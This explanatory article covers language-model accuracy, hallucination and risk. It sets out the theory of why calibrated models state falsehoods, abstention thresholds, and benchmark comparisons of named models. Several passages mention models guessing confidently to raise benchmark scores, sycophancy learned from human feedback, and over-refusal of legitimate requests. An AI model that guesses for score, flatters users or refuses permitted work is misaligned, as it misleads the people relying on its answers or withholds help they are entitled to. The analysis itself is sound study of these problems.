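# Accuracy and risk in systems that generate text, and how to use such systems

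## What accuracy and risk mean for systems that write text

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to look up facts, draft letters, summarise documents and write software. Most of what these systems write is correct, but some of it is wrong and may harm people who rely on it. Correct text can also do harm when it helps someone deceive or injure others. Accuracy is how often the text is right, and risk is how much harm may follow from it. Greater accuracy lowers some risks and can raise others, so the two need separate definitions.

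### How a language model produces text

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, reckon one token at about three quarters of an English word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might follow. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the calculation again on the longer text. For a passage of n tokens the probabilities multiply:

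P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". After "My neighbour's birthday is", it spreads the probability over many dates. Unless training has made "I don't know" a likely continuation, the program picks a date anyway.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a system into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

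Post-training makes the base model more useful and safer. Developers train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and reward outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For mathematics and code, they can also reward outputs that pass an objective check. They then connect the model to other components, such as a chat window, web search and guardrails, which are filters outside the model that can block its inputs and outputs. Users interact with this whole system, and a mistake or a refusal can come from any part of it.

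Truth is at most one aim among several in this process. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, notes that pre-training weights every token equally. In "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg", the number counts no more than the word "is". Human feedback adds other aims. Sharpton and colleagues trace sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, to this feedback. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, calls the systems "plausibility engines" because their makers optimise for things like speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction. Rewarding checkable answers comes closer to rewarding truth, but it works only for tasks with an objective check.

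### Fluency, accuracy and safety

Text is fluent if it reads naturally in its language, accurate if it is correct, and safe if it is unlikely to cause harm. Text can have any one of these properties without the other two, as three invented examples show.

| Text and setting | Fluent | Accurate | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This lift carries up to forty people," on a notice in a lift with room for eight | Yes | No | No |
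| "Mrs Hill lock broke, she away till Sunday," a true message to a burglar | No | Yes | No |
| "Capital of Australia are Sydney," in a party game where wrong answers win | No | No | Yes |

Safety depends on the setting as much as on the words. The message about Mrs Hill's lock would be harmless if sent to her locksmith.

Researchers have measured both fluent text that is inaccurate and accurate text that is not fluent. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn structured data into sentences in four languages. Another model scored each text from 1 to 5 for fluency and for faithfulness to the data. In Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers, the large models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness and 3.53 for fluency, a gap of 1.32 points, compared with 0.54 in English. The exact size of the gap is uncertain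 because the scoring model judged fluency more harshly than human annotators did, and by different amounts in different languages. A faithful text could also be untrue, because some of the data was deliberately false.

Translation into English shows the opposite pattern. In *ELR-1000* (2025), a study of endangered languages of India, translations scored higher for fluency than for fidelity to the source across nearly all models and languages. One speaker said she was going to cook a curry of star fruit and fish. Google's Gemini translated this as a fluent sentence about bamboo shoot and fish. When the researchers supplied context, the translation correctly mentioned star fruit, but the next sentence still listed a chopping board that the speaker had not mentioned.

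A reader who sees only the English cannot notice the bamboo. Clumsy prose is often a sign of a careless human author, but errors in generated text come with no such sign. As Sharpton and colleagues put it, a model delivers a fabricated citation with the same fluency and confidence as a real one. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or the year right.

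### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A system can respond to a factual question with a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, which means it declines to answer because the answer is too uncertain. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers incorrectly. Abstentions count as neither right nor wrong, so accuracy, the error rate and the share of abstentions add up to 100%.

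Suppose system A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B answers 70, gets 58 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 30. A is slightly more accurate but makes more than three times as many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the same pattern in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Anyone who ranks the two on accuracy alone will pick the model that gives users more false answers.

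A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Not every error is a hallucination; a spelling mistake, for example, is not. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a test may also mark a valid answer wrong because the answer is missing from the list that the test accepts.

The phrase "hallucination rate" has more than one meaning. Some researchers use it to mean the error rate. The AA-Omniscience benchmark instead divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. On that measure, system A scores 100% and system B scores 29%. A system with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions would also score 100%.

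A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. A system that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated but inaccurate, though its users know how often to expect a correct answer. If a system is right 90% of the time but always expresses certainty, its stated confidence doesn't help users find the 10% of answers that are wrong.

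### Risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For text that reaches many people, it helps to split the magnitude in two:

risk = chance of harm to each person exposed × severity of the harm × number of people exposed

A system that is right 99% of the time and never abstains will give 10,000 wrong answers if a million people each ask it one question. If the questions are about film trivia, the wrong answers do little harm. If they are about drug doses, the harm may be far greater, even though the accuracy is the same. For illustration, suppose one person in ten acts on a wrong dose without checking it, and one in twenty of those is seriously injured. The chance of serious injury per question is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005,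 which means about 50 serious injuries per million questions.

An improvement to 99.9% would cut the injuries to five, if nothing else changed. If people then asked the improved system ten times as many questions, the total would return to 50, although each person who asked would be safer than before. Severity also varies within a subject. Kalai and colleagues (2026) observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for a lift, and that overstating a capacity is worse than a small slip in study material.

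The product of probability and harm is a limited guide because it is the same for fifty injuries spread over a year as for fifty on one day, and can be the same for a near-certain nuisance as for an unlikely disaster. An organisation may reasonably weigh these differently. NIST calls the readiness to bear risk in pursuit of a goal "risk tolerance" and treats it as specific to each use. It also notes that the people harmed are not always users of the system, and that a system meant to replace human work needs to be compared with human performance. If the same people would otherwise consult a source that is wrong 2% of the time, and would trust it as much, the system with 10,000 wrong answers halves the harm.

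### Harm from false text and harm from correct text

The dose example is a malfunction, meaning that the system fails to do what its user wanted. Bengio and colleagues list documented cases, including legal briefs that cited nonexistent precedents and a promise of reduced fares for bereaved passengers under a nonexistent policy. They treat malicious use as a separate source of risk. For example, a system that writes working code can help someone write malware, which causes damage because its code works.

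A scam email is like malware in that both can do harm when the system completes its task correctly, even though the email is full of lies. The user asked for a convincing message that appeared to come from a bank, and the system wrote one. A test that counted completed tasks would score it as a success. Greater accuracy reduces the harm from malfunctions but can increase the harm from tasks the system should not have done.

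When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote that the model's better text could "advance both the beneficial and harmful applications of language models". They reasoned that many abuses, such as phishing, spam and misinformation, depend on people who can write well enough, and that a model able to do the writing removes this obstacle. They had monitored online forums where people discussed such abuse and had found little experimentation with language models and no successful use since the spring of 2019, but they expected that better reliability could change this. They gave the example of a disinformation bot whose output is reliable 99% of the time and incoherent 1% of the time. Its operator still needs a person to filter the output, which limits the scale of the operation. Occasional failures that endanger a patient asking about a dose therefore also give the public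 some protection from disinformation. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals were using AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, though systematic data on how often this happens remained scarce.

### Three trade-offs

In this field, "trade-off" can mean several things, including the choice between answering more questions and making fewer errors. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and the system abstained if the model judged that the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how harmful a wrong answer is relative to the value of a right one.

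The more often a system is right, the less reason its users see to check it, so a larger share of the remaining errors may go unnoticed. Developers cannot settle this trade-off with a threshold inside the model, because it also depends on users' workload and habits and on how easily they can verify an answer.

To block harmful text without blocking useful text, a system must tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. This is difficult because a nurse and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in the same words. If a guardrail scores each request for danger and blocks those above a cut-off, lowering the cut-off blocks more requests from both. Refusing the nurse is called over-refusal, and answering the poisoner is called harmful compliance.

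A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Training a system to write "I don't know" reduces false statements, but it does not stop the system from writing a scam email, because the email doesn't depend on facts the system is unsure of.

### Frontiers

Suppose a system can run at three settings. The boldest gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, the middle one gets 74 right and 10 wrong, and the most cautious gets 60 right and 3 wrong. These settings form a frontier, a set of options where improving on one measure means doing worse on the other. A setting with 70 right and 12 wrong would lie inside the frontier, and nobody should choose it because the middle setting is better on both measures. The choice among the three depends on how serious an error is.

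A better system can improve both faithfulness and fluency instead of trading one for the other. In the scores that Kochelka and colleagues report, the small model Gemma 4 E2B averaged 4.12 for faithfulness and 2.84 for fluency, while the larger Gemma 4 31B averaged 4.94 and 3.76. Choosing between the top models still involves a trade-off. gpt-oss-120b led on faithfulness, with 4.96 against 4.90 for Qwen3.5 122B, which led on fluency, with 4.15 against 3.98. Differences this small may be partly due to the scoring model.

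Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, can bring a similar gain on factual questions by turning some wrong answers and abstentions into right answers. But Sharpton and colleagues point out that a model can still misread a source it has retrieved, so the user now has to check what the source says instead of whether it exists.

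## Why accurate models still state falsehoods

A model that learns to imitate text also learns to imitate the errors in it, so mistakes in the training data explain some of a model's falsehoods, but not all. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. Their explanation, published first as a preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026, holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

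### From judging text to writing it

Kalai and colleagues link writing valid text to judging whether a given text is valid. A model that often misjudges validity must also write invalid text, and they quantify how often.

Every plausible text of a given kind belongs to either a set V of valid texts or a set E of errors. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that never produces an error. After pre-training, the model assigns each text x a probability p̂(x). The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to the texts in E.

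Now set a test. Half the items come from p, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The model serves as the judge. An item passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise the judge rejects it. If err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of items that the judge gets wrong, then for any model

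err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The 2 comes from the false texts that the judge passes. The model writes each of these with a probability above 1/|E|, but each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

The judge can also reject valid texts. The model gives each rejected text a low probability, so the valid ones among them get little in total. But a calibrated model gives the rejected texts as a group about as much probability as they have in the training distribution, so the rest of that probability must go to false texts.

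The term |V|/|E| is the highest total probability that the rejected valid texts can have. For a question about someone's birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, it is about 0.3%, or twice that if "I don't know" also counts as valid. For a true-or-false question it is 100%, which makes this bound useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the texts the judge passes and the total probability that the training distribution assigns to them. Pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model assigned those texts too little total probability, scaling up their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, so training that had reached its optimum would already have made that change.

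For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 days a probability of 1/365. That is just below the pass mark of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. Because no date passes, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

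Spelling and grammar follow patterns, unlike a stranger's birthday, which a model can't infer from other facts in its training data. A model that has seen enough correct spelling can tell whether a word in a new sentence is spelled correctly, and so it can spell correctly when it writes.

### Facts that appear once

How often a model has to guess depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data alone. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. By Turing's estimate, the next butterfly has a 20% chance of belonging to a species she hasn't caught. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

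Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same sort will be absent from the data. A calibrated pretrained model that states a date for these people is guessing, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors needn't be on the facts that appeared once, all of which the model may have memorised. Those facts indicate how many others are missing.

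The full bound again has corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term matters more than it seems to. With s at 20%, δ at zero and a million examples, it takes away nearly 12 percentage points and leaves a floor of about 8%. With a hundred million examples the floor is about 18%. The floor cannot be much higher than s in general, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about s when N is large.

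Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. In their example of posts about who ate what, where and why, if half of the posts appear exactly once in the training data, about half of the similar posts that a calibrated model generates should be false. The newer result holds even when the training text contains many abstentions. Someone who writes "I don't know" is reporting a gap in their own knowledge, which gives the model little help in finding the gaps in its training data.

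Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on bigram models, which are small enough to control and choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false share rose only half as much as the singleton rate, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it from the singleton rate.

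They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples, in some cases only 5% of them. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and it worked in six of the eight configurations they tested. The experiments also covered larger models of the kind behind current assistants, fine-tuned on short biographies. The results support the direction of the theory better than its exact numbers, which varied from one type of model to another.

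### Why capitals are safe and references are not

Nearly every country's capital appears in the training data many times, so s is close to zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. This doesn't prove a model will get capitals right, but in practice models rarely get them wrong.

Made-up references have been among the best-known hallucinations, although by the same logic they should be rare. Authors want people to find their work, so the title of an article tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that invented references come from a poor model of the facts, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala add that a network's parameters also have to hold many other kinds of information. On their account, looking references up in a database would help even if the database contained only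 the training data, but such a database would not help with a birthday that the data never included.

A model that is a poor fit for language makes errors regardless of how much data it is trained on. For example, a trigram model, an old type, predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If sentences about men and women are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

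Current models use far more context than earlier ones, but they process text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A better model can therefore avoid such errors without learning new facts.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the title of their paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Their result concerns calibrated models, and a finished system need not stay calibrated in their sense. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a fixed list of questions with correct answers, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. By their bound, a model that makes no errors must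 have a large δ, meaning it is poorly calibrated, whenever the facts are unlearnable.

Such a system no longer produces texts at the same frequencies as they occur in the training distribution, but it can still attach accurate confidence figures to its answers. This mismatch alone doesn't prevent falsehoods, since a model that confidently repeats one wrong date is also miscalibrated in this way.

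Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined how much abandoning calibration can help a model avoid falsehoods. Using Kalai and Vempala's framework, they measured the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million statements absent from the data, their bound implies that, with a probability of at least 90%, at least 99% of the model's innovation goes to false statements. Within this framework, a model is safe from stating falsehoods only if it never says anything new.

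The result assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the training data. This is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but wrong for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum that nobody has written before. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination without stopping the model from producing new statements. Their theorem is therefore a strong reason to distrust unsupported details, but only a weak reason to distrust reasoning.

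The practical way for a system that people use to avoid stating falsehoods is to abstain, though it then answers fewer questions. When the model has no information about a person's birthday, abstaining loses only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly. Much more is lost on questions where the model has a 60% chance of being right, because abstaining on 100 of them avoids about 40 wrong answers but loses about 60 right ones. Developers also have an incentive to let the model guess, since most tests give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

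### What search and other tools can remove

Search supplies facts that the training data lacked. If somebody has published a person's birthday, the system can find the page and copy the date. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because a check against the document could catch the mistake. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 improved more on these errors than on falsehoods with no source to check against. Similarly, a calculator can supply the answers to sums.

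Search can't answer every question. Most people's birthdays aren't published anywhere, and some questions have no answer. If a search finds nothing useful, the system again has to choose between guessing and abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess is the same as before. Search also does little to help a system count letters correctly. For some tasks, no tool is enough. A system asked to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key has no feasible way to do it, so the right response is "I don't know".

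### Valid text and the whole range of valid text

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a separate line of theory, "language generation in the limit", about what a learner could achieve with an endless supply of examples. A language here is any infinite set of strings, and the strings in it count as valid. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list that the learner knows, then shows the learner strings from it one by one, eventually including every string in that language. After each example, the learner must produce a valid string it has not been shown.

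In a toy language, every sentence has the form "The lift stops at floor n". The lift stops at every floor from its lowest one up, and there is no top floor. The lowest floor may be 0 or any basement floor (−1, −2 and so on), or there may be no lowest floor, in which case the lift stops at every floor.

The lift learner can easily avoid errors by naming a floor above the highest one mentioned so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved a similar result for every countable list of languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any such list, some learner will make only finitely many errors, whichever language the opponent picks. But the lift learner never mentions a basement, even if the lift serves thousands of them.

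Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked in *On the Limits of Language Generation* whether a learner can also achieve breadth, meaning that its possible outputs eventually include every valid string it has not yet seen. Either aim is trivial without the other. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out, in a related setting, that a generator that can produce every string has full breadth, while one that only repeats memorised examples avoids hallucination.

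No learner can achieve both for the lift. Suppose one could. We show it the floors of a lift whose lowest floor is 0 until its possible outputs are exactly the true sentences it has not seen. We then reveal floor −1 and continue as if that were the lowest until the outputs match again, then do the same with −2, and so on. Every floor eventually appears, so this lift has no lowest floor. But the learner's outputs keep returning to a range that has one, so they never settle on the full range. A learner that covers all basements from the start also fails, because it will state falsehoods forever if the lift does have a lowest floor.

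Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the same conflict arises for any list of languages where no learner could eventually identify the right one from examples alone. This includes most lists of interest. Their proof covers any generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do, and later work extended it. The conflict remains even if the learner may leave out a finite number of valid strings, provided that its range of outputs eventually stops changing.

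The conflict disappears if the learner also sees invalid strings marked as invalid. One reliable report that the lift does not stop at floor −3 proves that it has a lowest floor, and further examples will reveal which one. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with such negative examples, a learner can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list. They take this as support for human feedback in post-training, where people mark bad outputs. But real feedback covers far fewer falsehoods than the theorem requires, and people sometimes mislabel them.

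### Errors that never stop

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner eventually stops making errors, which no current language model does. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) therefore allows a learner to keep making errors forever but limits how often. It defines the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps at which the output is wrong. This rate differs from the AA-Omniscience measure of the same name, and a learner in this setting cannot abstain.

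For countable lists, the learner does not need the extra freedom. It can stop making errors and still produce at least half of the language, measured by counting strings in a fixed order. No learner can guarantee more than half, because the examples may use up the rest.

Collections too large to number behave differently. One example is the collection of all possible registers that assign each customer an account number, which can be any whole number. The opponent reveals the customers in order and, for each, picks a number that the learner has not yet guessed for that customer. This makes the learner's earlier guesses about the customer wrong, and the learner may not repeat the right entry once the opponent has shown it. The learner therefore never produces a correct entry. Like birthdays, the account numbers follow no pattern, and here the opponent can choose them after seeing the learner's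 guesses.

Between these extremes, Panigrahi and colleagues found that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection that some learner can handle at that rate but no learner can handle at a lower one. They also found collections for which allowing errors, however many, does not increase breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) reports that when a learner must produce the most important strings on time, never making an error severely limits breadth. An algorithm that makes occasional errors can offer guarantees on both breadth and timeliness.

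These games leave out much of what matters to a user. A learner that names ever higher floors succeeds, even though it doesn't help someone who wants to reach the basement. Kalavasis and colleagues say that most of their results extend to generators that respond to a prompt, but an error about a lift's capacity still counts the same as an error about its colour. The basic game also assumes that every example is true. Finally, a guarantee that errors will eventually stop doesn't limit how many examples that takes, whereas a real model trains on a finite amount of text.

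## When a system should answer and when it should say it does not know

Whether a system should give an uncertain answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. The rule that combines the two goes back to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper on pattern recognition was about machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The error penalty L is the cost of one wrong answer, measured in correct answers. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

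p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when p is greater than (1 − p) × L. Solving for p gives

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The last column below applies the rule to an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Average score for giving the 60% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 |
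| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

Someone who thinks one wrong drug dose does as much harm as 99 right ones do good should set L to 99 and require at least 99% confidence before the system answers.

A test can also apply the rule by rewarding abstention. If a wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 1, a score of t for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as a penalty of L. With 75% credit for abstaining, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it easier to understand.

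Neither number in the rule is easy to get. L depends on what the user will do with the answer, and the probability p has to come from some measure of the model's confidence, which may be badly calibrated.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy sets L at zero, so the threshold is also zero. An abstention always scores zero, while any answer with some chance of being right scores above zero on average. A model that guesses 10,000 birthdays about which it has no information will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, which gives it a higher accuracy score than abstaining on all 10,000.

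Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response that contains factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so the scoring affects what the finished models do.

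OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty L greater than zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking. The ranking therefore rules out plain accuracy as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether a model should answer at 10% confidence or wait for 90%.

### The curve of errors against questions answered

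A system that can rank its answers by confidence can give only those above any chosen confidence level and abstain on the rest. Two standard measures of the result are coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Unlike the error rate, selective risk does not count abstentions.

A hypothetical system faces 100 questions in five groups of 20. Its answers have a 95% chance of being right in the first group, and 80%, 60%, 30% and 5% in the next four. The table shows the expected result if the system stops answering after each group.

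| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Score at L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 19 | 18 | 16 | **10** |
| 40 | 35 | 5 | 13% | 35 | 30 | **20** | −10 |
| 60 | 47 | 13 | 22% | 47 | **34** | 8 | −70 |
| 80 | 53 | 27 | 34% | 53 | 26 | −28 | −190 |
| 100 | 54 | 46 | 46% | **54** | 8 | −84 | −360 |

Selective risk rises with coverage. Chow's rule gives the best stopping point at each penalty, shown in bold. The last group adds one right answer and 19 wrong ones, so answering it is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is less than one nineteenth of the credit for a correct answer.

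Changing the threshold moves a system along its curve. Learning more facts or estimating confidence better can lower the whole curve, and better confidence estimates can do so even if the system learns nothing new. If the invented system couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones, each answer would have the same 54% chance of being right, so at L = 3 it should answer nothing and would score 0. With good confidence estimates, it scores 20 points using the same knowledge.

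### Two models on SimpleQA

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues published SimpleQA results for the two OpenAI models compared earlier. o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-mini, listed there as gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The two models score the same when

24 − 75L = 22 − 26L

which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. o4-mini is the better choice only for someone to whom a wrong answer costs less than about 4% of what a correct answer is worth. Such a person would accept 24 more wrong answers to get one more right.

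On SimpleQA with L = 1, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-mini scores −4, so a system that always abstained would beat both with a score of 0. GPT-5-mini's score falls below zero once L exceeds about 0.85. SimpleQA is a hard test, and both models would do better on everyday questions.

When Kalai and colleagues ran the test again for their 2026 paper, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The break-even penalty was about 0.08, double the earlier figure but still tiny. They also told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini then came out ahead, with 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%, so o4-mini's higher accuracy in the ordinary test had come from its readiness to guess.

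When given the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about six more right. Abstaining on those additional questions as a group was therefore the better choice for anyone to whom an error does more than about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Chow's score with L = 1. It also reports accuracy and the hallucination rate defined earlier. Because that rate leaves out correct answers, one has to convert it before comparing models at other penalties:

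error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Converting hallucination rates to error rates can change a comparison between models considerably. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for the previous model, Claude Fable 5. The new model's hallucination rate was nine points higher, but its error rate was only about two points higher, at 23.8% against 22.0%. Its accuracy was also nearly two points higher, so the two models score about the same when an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good (L = 1). Fable 5.1 is better at lower values of L and Fable 5 at higher ones.

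OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was close to both. On the same version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave it a net score of 44 and Fable 5.1 a score of 43, although Fable 5.1 had the higher accuracy. Fable 5.1 would therefore have the higher net score if the penalty for a wrong answer were somewhat below 1.

In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on the harder set, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures implies an error rate of about 12%. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) had found that even the best models scored slightly above zero.

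An error rate of 12% is still too high for some purposes. Fable 5.2 outscores a system that always abstains when L is below 79/12, or about 6.6. At L = 9, it would score −29 on these questions. Someone with that penalty needs the model to abstain more often than it does by default, or a filter that holds back its less certain answers.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Their error rates must be below 4%, since the hallucination rate is a share of only the questions they did not get right. Fable 5.2 has a higher net score than Carbon, so Carbon can overtake it only at a penalty above 1, and the exact penalty depends on Carbon's accuracy. If Carbon got 60% of questions right, its error rate would be 1.6% and it would overtake Fable at a penalty of about 1.8. If it got 40% right, its error rate would be 2.4% and the penalty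 would have to be about 4.1.

A low hallucination rate is a poor measure of how much a model knows, since a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%, and on the older version the tiny MiniCPM5-1B came first with 1%. Kalai and colleagues point out that recognising its limits can be easier for a small model. If it knows no Māori, it can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

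The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a rate of 25%, since 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right were answered wrongly. If it then learns to answer 20 of the 30 abstained questions correctly, its rate doubles to 50% (10 of 20), although it makes no more errors than before.

### Stating the penalty in the question

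Ordinary test questions don't include L, the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can't take it into account. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question. For example, the instructions might be that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain when its confidence is below 50%. The same model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain more often when the penalty is high.

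They tested the idea with the consistency check described earlier, in which the system abstains if a model's two answers to a question disagree. The check had these effects on SimpleQA when the question included no scoring rule. The error rates follow from the scores they report at L = 0 and L = 1.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Error rate without check | Error rate with check | Check pays if L exceeds |
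|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, but a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would not.

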